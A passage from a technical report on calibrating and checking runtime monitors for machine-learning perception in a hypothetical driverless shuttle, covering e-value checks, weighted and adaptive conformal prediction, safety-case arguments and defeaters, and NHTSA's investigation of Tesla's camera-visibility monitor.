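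Cai and Koutsoukos tested the method on a simulated car that had to brake for an obstacle about 100 metres ahead. They trained the distance-estimation network in light rain and then increased the rain. The detector raised very few false alarms and reacted in less than a second. But the car was travelling at 90 to 100 km/h, so it could cover more than a quarter of the distance in a second.

Unfamiliar objects can be harder to detect than rain. A version of the method was trained on airport photographs of aircraft and ground vehicles, then tested on whether it flagged people as unfamiliar. Koutsoukos reports an AUROC of about 0.85, which means that if you pair a random photograph of a person with a random one of a familiar object, the method rates the person as less unusual in about 15% of pairs. He also proposes weighting the parts of each image by how much they affect the network's output,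 so that irrelevant details count for less.

### Betting against the promised miss rate

The same kind of bet works on outcomes. Suppose the monitor's calibration promises that it misses at most 5% of perception failures. The engineers confirm failures in service from another source and record whether the monitor raised an alarm for each. Their check bets that the true miss rate is 15%. Each case multiplies the evidence by the probability of the result under the bet, divided by its probability under the promise:

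- a miss multiplies it by 0.15 / 0.05 = 3
- a success multiplies it by 0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 0.895

The running product is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the promise is true. Here the average factor at a miss rate of exactly 5% is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1. After *N* failures with *k* misses,

E = 3^k × 0.895^(N − k).

One possible record looks like this:

| Failures so far | Misses so far | Evidence |
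|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 6 | 17 |
| 41 | 7 | 50 |

The alarm level for the e-value is 20. If the promise is true, the e-value has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching that level, no matter how often the engineers check it. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% limit on false rejections would already have rejected the promise at five misses in 40, but only if the engineers had decided in advance to test once, after exactly 40 failures. Reaching the alarm level takes stronger evidence because the engineers can check the e-value after every case.

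The size of the bet determines which miss rates the check can detect. If the true miss rate is 40%, as in the shuttle's fog tests, the evidence reaches 20 after about ten failures on average. At 15% it takes about 50 failures, and at 10% more than 300. Below about 9% the evidence tends to shrink, so the check will probably never detect that the monitor misses 8% of failures instead of 5%.

Valentin points out that the average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if they use the same data. The engineers can therefore bet on 8%, 15% and 40% at once and average the results. They can also keep a separate e-value for each of ten weather conditions. If the e-value for fog reaches 200 while the other nine stay near zero, the average reaches 20.

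A long record of good performance can delay the alarm. If the monitor misses exactly five of the first 100 failures, the evidence falls to 0.006. If the miss rate then rises to 15%, it takes about 120 more failures for the evidence to reach 20, compared with about 50 from a fresh start. The engineers could restart the evidence every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance within 5% over a year, they would have to raise the alarm level from 20 to 240.

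As in the tests before release, all frames of one failure have to count as one case because they are dependent. Counting three frames of the same missed pedestrian separately would raise the evidence from 1 to 27 and set off an alarm. More generally, an e-value is valid only if the promised rate holds at every step, given everything that has happened so far, which Valentin notes is stricter than being right on average.

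### Drift in a robot's position estimates

Valentin tested an e-value check on a simulated robot that estimated its position from distances to fixed beacons. The robot drifted steadily, but the program that estimated its position did not allow for drift, so its estimates could become overconfident. At each step the check picked a random direction, worked out a 90% interval for the robot's position along it, and recorded whether the true position fell inside. Each setting had 20 runs of 500 steps:

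| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | – |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | 143 |

Valentin regards this as the behaviour a safety case needs, because alarms come earlier and more often as the error grows. But even at twice the baseline drift, 11 of the 20 runs ended without an alarm. An assessor could cite the experiment as evidence that alarms are informative, but the absence of an alarm over 500 steps is weak evidence that the monitor is calibrated. The check also used the robot's true position, which is available in a simulator but usually not on a real robot.

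When such a check fails, Valentin suggests widening all the predicted intervals until they pass. This reduces overconfidence but makes decisions more cautious and usually worsens performance.

### Checking a safety certificate without outcome labels

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to accumulate evidence before anything goes wrong. A *barrier certificate* assigns every state of a system a nonnegative number that is at least 1 in unsafe states. If the number does not rise on average from one step to the next, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value. A system that starts at 0.05 therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying safe. When developers learn the certificate from data, the number may rise on average in some states, and this bound is then unjustified.

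The monitor bets that the number will rise. Each step multiplies the evidence by

1 + stake × change in the number.

With a stake of 5, a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the evidence by 1.10. The monitor sets the stake before each step, raising it when recent changes have been mostly upwards and setting it to zero when they have been mostly downwards. It needs only the system's state at each step, not a calibration set or a record of accidents. On the shuttle, that state would include the positions of pedestrians, so the monitor would miss any pedestrians that the detection system missed.

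Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a learned controller for a robot arm. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand with a constant force, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. An alarm stopped the arm. They also varied how the alarm threshold changed during a run:

| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs, out of 180 |
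|---|---|---|
| No monitor or stop | – | 83 |
| Lower at the start | 27% | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| Higher at the start | 10% | 65 |

In some of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Stopping the arm only reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10 out of 180, because the faults had already ruined most of the tasks.

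An alarm from this monitor means that the certificate is probably invalid, not that danger is likely. In one simulated system with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs set off an alarm although none became unsafe. A run can also head for danger without setting off an alarm if the certificate already allowed for that risk. Cao and colleagues therefore present the monitor as an audit of the certificate.

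### Reweighting old calibration data

Once a check has found a change, the engineers may be able to correct the alarm threshold without collecting a new calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced *weighted conformal prediction*, which gives more weight to calibration cases from conditions that have become more common. The weight is

w(x) = frequency of input *x* in service / frequency of *x* in the calibration data.

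Suppose 10 of the shuttle's 100 calibration faults happened at dusk, but 40% of its faults in service happen then. Each dusk fault gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and each other fault gets 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67. The engineers set the threshold from the weighted scores. They can estimate the weights from unlabelled images, provided perception's failure rate at dusk hasn't changed since calibration.

The method assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed. A fault at dusk must still produce the same range of scores as dusk faults did in the calibration data, and a new camera network could easily change that range. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the other main condition, that inputs in service must lie within the range of the calibration inputs. If no calibration fault happened in fog, the method has no fog faults to weight. The frequencies of the inputs must also be known or estimated very accurately.

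Even when all this holds, the method gives up some reliability, because a few heavily weighted cases now determine much of the threshold. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a rule of thumb for the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

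In the dusk example this is 100² / 200, so the 100 faults count as about 50. The loss can be much greater in formal guarantees. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where one rare group of inputs has a weight of about 21 and all the others have a weight of about 0.99. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller. The basic weighted conformal guarantee, like the ordinary one, holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

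### Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

*Adaptive conformal inference* makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted error rate each time an outcome becomes known:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

Here α is the error rate the engineers want, α_t is the rate they currently use to set the threshold, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. The step size γ, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005, controls how fast the threshold moves. With that step size and α = 0.05, a missed failure lowers α_t by 0.00475, which makes the monitor raise alarms more readily. A caught failure raises α_t by 0.00025, so 19 caught failures cancel one miss.

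They prove that, after *T* outcomes, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This holds for any sequence of data, but the limit tightens slowly. For the shuttle, it is about 191/*T* after *T* confirmed failures. The miss rate could still be 24% after 1,000 failures, and it takes about 19,000 to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target.

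The guarantee holds without assumptions because the method can always compensate for past errors. After enough misses, α_t falls below zero and the monitor raises an alarm constantly, which makes further misses impossible. A long-run miss rate of 5% can therefore include a dangerous period with many misses, followed by a period of constant alarms.

Suppose fog arrives suddenly, and the threshold is low enough for fog only once α_t has dropped from 5% to 0.5%. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.00475, so the shuttle has to miss about ten failures before the threshold is right. A step size ten times as large would need only one miss, but would also make the threshold jump after every isolated miss on a clear day. Gibbs and Candès describe this as a trade-off between adaptability and stability.

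The method was tested on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, where the outcome of each prediction is known the next day, and it worked well. For four of the stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, 90% prediction intervals with a fixed α clearly failed in some periods, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% when averaged over two years. Two weeks of poor coverage could be fatal on a shuttle, yet they would barely change a two-year average.

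Later methods react faster. The method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, adapts to the size of the shift and bounds short-term errors under fewer assumptions. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises old predictions when new data arrive. In its simulations, interval coverage stayed near the 90% target after a sudden shift, while competing methods adapted poorly. Ordinary adaptive inference averaged 91% to 96% coverage over whole runs in those simulations, so the average did not reveal the problem after the shift.

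Adaptive methods suit predictions whose outcomes arrive quickly and whose errors do little harm. Cao and Bansal use the update rule this way in their safety filter, where each prediction error becomes known a moment later and most errors are small and harmless. Adaptive methods are much less suited to pedestrian detection, where a missed pedestrian could be hurt before the method adjusts.

### Separate estimates for each situation

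An average can also hide a condition in which the system fails. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and count successes and failures in each. For *r* successes and *s* failures, the estimated success rate is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2),

and the uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2). The added numbers represent two imaginary earlier cases, one of each kind, which keep a single observation from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%.

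Herd and colleagues applied this to a network that detects people and vehicles in street photographs. For people, the results included:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

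They use the estimates to decide whether to improve the network or test more. They would improve the network when recall is low and uncertainty is low, and test more when recall appears adequate but uncertainty is high. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the group that needs more testing, and say this would justify either restricting deployment in those conditions or collecting more data. The case for restriction looks stronger than they suggest, because if the 22 people are independent cases, an exact calculation gives a 95% upper limit of about 45% on recall in fog, well below the overall 65%. However, several of them may have appeared in the same photograph, which would weaken the evidence.

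The shuttle often cannot determine with certainty which situation it is in. If it assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to clear air when a failure occurs, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear air. Wrong labels make the situations look more alike and affect small counts most. Finer divisions leave fewer cases in each situation, which reduces precision.

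CUBICS treats each situation's failure rate as fixed and never discounts old data. Suppose an update cuts the network's recall in clear daylight from 65% to 40%. After 400 new cases, the combined estimate would still be 63%, because the 4,242 old cases outweigh them. Engineers should therefore restart the counts with every new version. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall estimate ignores any situation that nobody has listed or encountered.

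### The check has its own range

Each of these checks can also fail. Engineers choose SafeML's distance threshold using the changes they have seen, and a different change may affect the network without altering the measured distance. Cai and Koutsoukos's strangeness score comes from a neural network that may also behave unexpectedly on new images. Adding a monitor to watch the check would not solve the problem, because that monitor would need checking too.

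An e-value check on outcomes shortens the regress of monitors that need their own monitors. It has no learned component and does not need to recognise the weather. It relies mainly on correct outcome labels and on cases that are not duplicates, both of which people can audit. But the labels are expensive, and a fleet may not collect them.

The greatest danger is to collect labels only when the monitor raises an alarm. Every confirmed failure is then one that the monitor caught, so the evidence of excess misses can only shrink. Adaptive conformal inference would do worse, because it would count each caught failure as a success and keep raising the permitted miss rate, from 5% to 10% after 200 caught failures, making the monitor less sensitive.

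The shuttle's engineers need to review a random sample of the moments when the monitor raised no alarm. On dry days, the monitor misses a failure in about one of every 930 such moments, so finding ten misses means reviewing more than 9,000. Engineers can review fewer moments by using a second sensor to pick out suspicious ones, but this will leave out failures that neither sensor detects.

Reviewers also overlook failures. Suppose the monitor misses 10 failures in 100 and the reviewers overlook half of those 10. They will record 5 misses among 95 failures, so the apparent miss rate will be 5.3% instead of 10%, and the check will show almost nothing wrong. The engineers can estimate how much reviewers overlook by planting known failures in the sample. They should also record the range of the check, as they did for the monitor, including the source of the labels and the conditions in which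 someone has verified them.

### When to restrict, recalibrate or withdraw

The engineers should decide before launch what each result will lead to, because there will be pressure to explain an alarm away once the shuttle is carrying passengers. A workable rule for the shuttle could be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Recent inputs differ from the calibration data, outcomes unknown | Restrict operation at once and collect labelled cases |
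| New camera or new version of the camera network | Restrict operation until the engineers have recalibrated |
| Evidence of excess misses passes 20 in one recognisable condition | Exclude the condition and recalibrate for it |
| Evidence passes 20 generally, but scores still separate failures from normal driving | Restrict operation and recalibrate |
| Evidence passes 20 and scores no longer separate them | Withdraw the monitor |
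| Outcome labels stop arriving | Restrict operation, and withdraw the monitor if they do not resume by a fixed date |

Input changes lead to restricted operation rather than withdrawal because they do not show that the monitor is wrong. A restriction is also quick to lift if the labelled cases show that the monitor is still calibrated.

Once the evidence has passed 20, the alarm stands even if later successes bring the evidence back down. The engineers need to find the cause, and if they recalibrate the monitor, they have to repeat the pre-release test of its miss rate with fresh failures. Reweighted or adaptive thresholds can reduce the risk in the meantime, but they do not replace this test.

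If the monitor is withdrawn, every permission that depended on it must be withdrawn too. For example, if the shuttle may drive at 18 km/h only because the monitor checks the camera network, then without the monitor it may drive only as fast as the engineers can justify from the laser and the brakes alone.

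## Arguing in a safety case that the monitor can be relied on

The shuttle may drive at 18 km/h only because its engineers trust the monitor. The safety case has to show why they trust it, in enough detail for an independent assessor to check the reasoning. The engineers have calibration data, test results and service records, but they also have to explain why these measurements are a guide to future driving.

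### An argument for the shuttle

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl. Their safety cases consist of claims about the system, supporting evidence, and arguments that link the two. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers break it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one.

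For the shuttle, a useful claim is about how often perception is about to fail while the monitor is silent. Suppose the engineers have repeated their measurements with the four-second horizon. In dry daylight, perception becomes inadequate within the next four seconds in 3% of moments, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. In the tests before release it missed 15 of 300 failures, which puts the miss rate below 7.6% at 95% confidence. Bayes' rule then gives

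P(failure within four seconds | silence) = (0.03 × 0.076) / (0.03 × 0.076 + 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 0.25%.

With a small margin, the engineers claim 0.3%:

| Part of the argument | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | While the monitor is silent, perception becomes inadequate within four seconds in at most 0.3% of moments | The parts below |
| Range | Fixed loop, dry daylight with a stated share of dusk, up to 18 km/h, one numbered version of the camera network, score used only to trigger braking | Written range, software and maintenance records |
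| Performance inside the range | The monitor misses at most 7.6% of failures | 15 misses in 300 failures on real drives |
| Performance outside the range | The miss rate could be as high as 11% in light rain and 51% in fog, and nobody has tested darkness | Tests by condition |
| Response | The shuttle stops gently at an alarm and drives at no more than 7 km/h outside the range | Brake tests, separate tests at 7 km/h |
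| Checks in service | The engineers will notice if the miss rate rises well above 7.6% | Random review of silent moments, running e-value |

The table leaves out the most important step, the *side claim*. Bloomfield and colleagues use this term for a statement of why the parts together support the claim above them. Here the side claim is that failures in service will resemble the 300 in the test and will be about as common as they were in the calibration drives. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their diagrams to save space, but say that a real case would have to state and justify them. They consider the structure of the argument in their monitor template unremarkable, and say the important reasoning is in the side claim about how the component, monitor and recovery action work together.

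### Attacking the argument

A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is only a reason to doubt it. The monitor missed 24 of the 60 failures in fog, which rebuts any claim that it works well in fog. The lack of test data for low sun only undercuts the claim that the monitor works well in low sun, because the monitor might still work there.

Perception may fail more often in service than the engineers measured. Even if the monitor stays exactly as good, the 0.3% limit no longer holds once perception is inadequate in more than about 3.6% of moments, which is only slightly above the measured 3%. The engineers can answer this defeater by reviewing a random sample of all moments, using a second source to establish the truth. If the real figure is still 3%, they need about 5,600 independent moments to have an 80% chance of showing that it is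 below 3.6%.

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues describe a check that takes less work and runs all the time. In their example, engineers accept a classifier because it is right 87% of the time and a certain kind of object appears only once every ten hours, giving about one error every 77 hours. A monitor counts how often the classifier reports the object and triggers a review if the rate changes. But the count comes from the classifier, so it omits any object the classifier fails to recognise. Neither check can establish how often perception will fail next winter.

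Suppose that none of the 300 test failures happened in glare. The engineers could drive into low sun until they have recorded 38 failures. If the monitor misses none of them, its miss rate in glare is below 7.6% at 95% confidence. Or they could keep the shuttle off west-facing streets before sunset and exclude glare from the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues list both more testing and operational restrictions as remedies. They held two workshops to find defeaters, with people from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and outside experts on autonomous systems. Such workshops are useful, but they don't address conditions that no participant thinks of.

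Retraining the camera network undercuts the 7.6%, because all 300 failures came from the old network. Some monitors depend on the network more directly than others. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a network that learns to output a confidence *c* along with its prediction *P*. During training, the software scores the mixture

c × P + (1 − c) × T,

where *T* is the correct answer, and adds a penalty for low confidence. The network therefore does best by lowering *c* only when *P* is likely to be wrong. The result is not a probability, so engineers have to find an alarm threshold by testing, and they have to find it again after any change to the network. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this may be impractical for some applications.

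They contrast this with *attribution-based confidence*, which makes small changes to the most influential parts of an input and counts how often the network's answer stays the same. Because the method treats the network as a black box, developers can keep the same monitor software when they retrain. However, it detects unfamiliar inputs poorly, because a network may give the same wrong answer to all the slightly altered versions. Retraining can still change the monitor's miss rate, which developers can measure only from fresh failures of the new network.

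A planner that selects paths by the monitor's score calls for different evidence. The written range permits the score only to trigger braking, so the engineers can show that the planner has no access to the score and that nobody has changed this since the tests. If the developers want the planner to use the score, they must measure the monitor again on the paths the planner chooses. Even without access to the score, a controller can learn to avoid the alarms. Terrosi and colleagues leave to future work whether training a controller on the monitor's alerts would reduce detection coverage further. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss attackers who design inputs to distort a monitor's confidence, but their list of example defeaters does not include a planner that selects by that confidence, so engineers who work only from the list would probably overlook the problem.

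The network and the monitor share a camera, which weakens this argument less if the engineers labelled the 300 failures from another source. If a laser or a person on board identified what was in front of the shuttle, the 15 misses already include pedestrians who did not show up in the image. If the labels came from the camera's recordings, those pedestrians are missing from the data and the true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

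Sharing between components matters more when engineers multiply their failure rates. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of two detectors that have separate cameras and each find 85% of vehicles. They multiply the two 15% miss rates to claim that both detectors miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time, which again requires evidence that the failures are independent. For the shuttle, nobody yet knows how often the camera and the laser fail together in fog.

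### When a defeater comes true in service

In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method, engineers carry out an impact assessment when a trigger goes off, for example because the fleet misses 10% more pedestrians than in testing. They check every branch of the argument that refers to the trigger and look for the cause. The test cases may not have represented the operating conditions, another part of the vehicle may have deteriorated, or somebody may have set the trigger too low. If the engineers can show that the claim still holds, they record this rebuttal in the safety case. Otherwise they must limit the fleet's speed, keep it out of certain places or, in extreme cases, ground it, and the safety case must state these limits for as long as they apply.

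Vardal and colleagues likewise include both the vehicle's own fallback and the impact on the safety case in the response to a serious monitor warning.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow the rebuttal that a trigger went off in an isolated case, under unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. An assessor should be slow to accept this. In the earlier example, fog was present for only 1% of the shuttle's driving but accounted for about 62% of the failures that the monitor missed. The engineers should therefore state how often the unusual condition occurs and show that the claim still holds when they include it at that frequency.

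The process also depends on somebody receiving the information. For a road vehicle, it may be spread among the manufacturer, fleet owners, independent garages and private owners, possibly in several countries. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore want the operator's procedures to name an organisation responsible for collecting that information. They also want regular reviews of the safety case, even when no trigger has occurred.

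### What the published guidance covers

The University of York has published two methods for building safety cases. AMLAS, from 2021, covers a single machine-learning component. Picardi and colleagues describe its six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and comes with a pattern for the argument based on them. The shuttle's error predictor is a learned component, so the engineers would have to follow AMLAS for the monitor as well as for the camera network. SACE, from 2022, covers the whole autonomous system in its environment, so the argument about how the monitor and fallback work together belongs in the system-level safety case.

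Adelard's templates contain the most detailed treatment of monitors. They call for more confidence in the monitor than in the learned component, an analysis of common-cause failures, and an effective recovery action when the system leaves its permitted conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the monitor in their example because it might make the monitor's behaviour impossible to verify. The shuttle's error predictor does use machine learning. For such monitors, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest arguing from measured reliability instead of correctness, as the shuttle's engineers do with their 7.6% figure. The monitor template does not cover a monitor that goes out of date as the sensors learn or the environment changes, but a separate template for changes does.

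The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, has published three editions of its safety objectives for autonomous systems, in 2019, 2020 and 2022. The latest, SCSC (2022), includes the objective "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." If the shuttle's engineers followed only this objective, they would prepare for conditions missing from the camera network's training data. They might still overlook rain that is in the training data but not in the monitor's calibration data. SCSC expects evidence that developers have met each objective, but leaves the method to them. It states that the objectives are not yet "proven through use", although several projects have applied them.

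*Crafting ML components in safety critical systems* (Bondavalli, 2024) explains how two ISO standards divide the hazards of road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because the intended function is insufficient or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. If a monitor misses a pedestrian in fog while its hardware and software work as designed, the hazard falls under ISO 21448. Bondavalli's examples of insufficiency include confidence scores that do not indicate the probability of being correct. Under the heading of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, he asks which safety metrics developers must measure and what values are acceptable. He raised these questions in February 2024, and ISO published the specification later that year. The shuttle's engineers answered the same questions for themselves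 when they chose 0.3%.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), better known as UL 4600, covers how to build and evaluate the safety argument for a self-driving vehicle. The latest edition, the third, came out in March 2023 and added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the driving, so a developer cannot argue that an attendant will notice failures the monitor misses. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy mention that the 2020 edition suggested safety performance indicators, which are measures of safety that the operator tracks in service. The shuttle's miss rate could be one.

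Aviation rules are still changing. Besides the draft guidance on monitoring inputs and outputs, EASA has published a second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. In late 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers systems that assist a person and systems that work together with one. An unsupervised aircraft, like the driverless shuttle, would fall outside both groups.

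In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring and control over which version is in use. These correspond closely to the out-of-range tests, service checks and version records in the shuttle's argument. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into requirements for the learned part. The shuttle's engineers have to do this when they derive the monitor's calibrated range from the shuttle's intended operating conditions.

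### Separate evidence or a joint test

Engineers traditionally change a safety-critical system as little as possible and document each change. Terrosi and colleagues point out that machine learning encourages frequent updates, and that developers cannot document changes in what a network has learned in a way that would help to verify it. The safety case therefore needs a rule for deciding how much of the existing evidence still applies after an update.

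Under the least demanding rule, engineers test only the new controller after each update and reuse their earlier measurement of the monitor's detection coverage. Terrosi and colleagues say that people often advocate assessing the controller and monitor separately, but they call this solution "illusory" because detection coverage depends on the controller. They want a quantitative assessment of the whole architecture at every change.

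Bloomfield and colleagues take a view between these positions. Their templates have separate branches for the component, the monitor and the recovery action, but also require a justification for combining them. After a change, they expect an impact assessment, regression tests to show that the new network performs as well as the old one, and perhaps a phased release, in which a few vehicles use the new version first. A regression test of the network alone would not be enough. In the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, the final version of the controller would have passed such a test easily, yet the complete vehicle crashed more often with it than with an earlier version.

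Picardi and colleagues at York report that current practice after retraining is to reassess the component from the beginning and write a new safety case. To reduce this work, they propose keeping parts of the old case. If developers freeze most of a network and retrain only some layers on a small set of new data, engineers might not have to reassess the frozen layers or the old data. They would still have to update the monitors and judge the impact of each change. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for assuring part of a network in this way. They also say that even small changes in the data may affect a network unpredictably, which is a reason to doubt that freezing most layers keeps most of the failures the same. For example, a change to the last layer could alter which pedestrians the shuttle's network misses.

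If engineers reuse an old coverage figure, their prediction is wrong by the factor

actual accident rate / predicted rate = (1 − new coverage) / (1 − old coverage).

The predicted accident rate was 39% too low, averaged over all the simulated traffic levels. The error can be much larger for a good monitor. If coverage falls from 99% to 95%, accidents are five times as frequent as predicted. Reusing the old coverage figure is therefore more dangerous the more a safety case depends on the monitor. Coverage can also rise with training, as it did between two of the five simulated controllers, but engineers cannot count on that.

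Joint testing on the road is very slow. To show with 95% confidence that unhandled failures occur less than once per 100,000 km, the shuttle's engineers would need about 300,000 km without one. A single shuttle driving 150 km a day would take five and a half years to cover that distance. Ordinary cars in the United States have about 2 crashes per million miles, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. To show that it matches that rate, every new version of a driverless car would need to drive about 1.5 million miles without a crash.

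Testing the monitor separately from the perception system reduces the driving needed only when engineers can produce perception failures in a simulator or reuse those of an earlier version. If perception fails once per 1,000 km and the target is less than one missed failure per 100,000 km, the monitor must miss fewer than 1% of failures. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 failures with no misses, and collecting them on the road would take about 299,000 km. Simulated or reused failures may differ from those the current version will have.

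A simulator can also make joint testing practical. If the shuttle's engineers simulate enough driving to collect 300 failures of each new version, they have about a 95% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10%, with a 5% risk of rejecting a version that is no worse. The simulation should also let the monitor brake whenever it raises an alarm because, as Terrosi and colleagues note, a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely without the monitor but that make the monitor brake dangerously. The result depends on the simulator's accuracy, so the engineers still need some real failures from the new version to check it.

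Separate evidence can stay valid after the camera network is retrained if the monitor is simple enough that it may be perfect, as in Littlewood and Rushby's bound, because retraining gives such a monitor no new faults. The shuttle's braking-distance check is simple, but a simple design does not make a monitor perfect. Terrosi and colleagues tested another simple braking check, and it averted only 54% to 76% of the crashes, depending on the controller and the traffic. Once engineers know that a monitor misses some hazards, they have to measure its coverage.

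Joint reassessment is the better rule wherever the safety case depends on a measured miss rate, because reusing old coverage can hide a rise in accidents. But joint testing takes money and time, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that delaying an update may be riskier than releasing it if the old version has a critical flaw. In that case, the engineers can release the new version under restrictions that would be safe without the monitor, such as driving at 7 km/h, and lift them after the joint test.

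### Questions for the assessor

An assessor can ask the engineers about each defeater. If the engineers have no good answer, they should either exclude the condition from the claim or show that the shuttle is safe under that condition without the monitor.

| Defeater | Question | Insufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception fails more often than measured | When and where did you measure how often it fails, and at what frequency would your claim stop being true? | "There have been few alarms" |
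| The calibration data lack glare | How many failures in low sun did you test, and how many did the monitor miss? | "The average miss rate is low" |
| Developers have retrained the network or controller | Did the version now in use produce the failures in your test? | "The new version is more accurate" |
| The planner selects by the score | What can read the score, and has anyone used scores or alarm counts to choose a path, a version or a threshold? | "The planner's paths all score well" |
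| The monitor and the network share a camera | How did you establish the truth for each failure, and would that method reveal a pedestrian whom the camera cannot see? | "The monitor runs different software" |

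## Two field cases: Tesla's visibility monitor and satellite-guided landing

The questions about a monitor's range in the hypothetical shuttle also apply to two real systems. Tesla's driver-assistance software has a monitor for poor camera visibility, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether it detects glare, fog and dust in time. Aircraft that land by satellite navigation calculate a limit on their position error, and solar storms in 2003 produced errors that the calculation had not allowed for.

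### How the Tesla investigation developed

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. Its camera software is the monitored component, and the driver is the fallback. The monitor, which NHTSA calls the *degradation detection system*, is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility becomes too poor and warn the driver.

Tesla's cars used to have radar as well as cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed its visibility monitor when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, and installed it through a software update. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA gives both dates but does not claim that the report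 prompted the update.

NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and estimates that 2.4 million vehicles had the system. At that stage, the alleged defect was that the system failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

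On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles. It also narrowed the allegation to the monitor, which it suspects of failing to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver appropriately. Poor camera performance in fog may be tolerable in a supervised car if the driver is warned in time, so the case now depends largely on the warning. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, so the defect remains an allegation.

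### What the nine crashes can show

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor may fail in the same conditions as the cameras, but the public documents do not explain how it works.

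The monitor's miss rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes, because the agency learned of each one only because something had gone wrong. The file contains no drives on which the monitor warned the driver and nothing happened. Nine missed warnings would be a miss rate of 10% if there had been 90 dangerous situations, but 0.1% if there had been 9,000.

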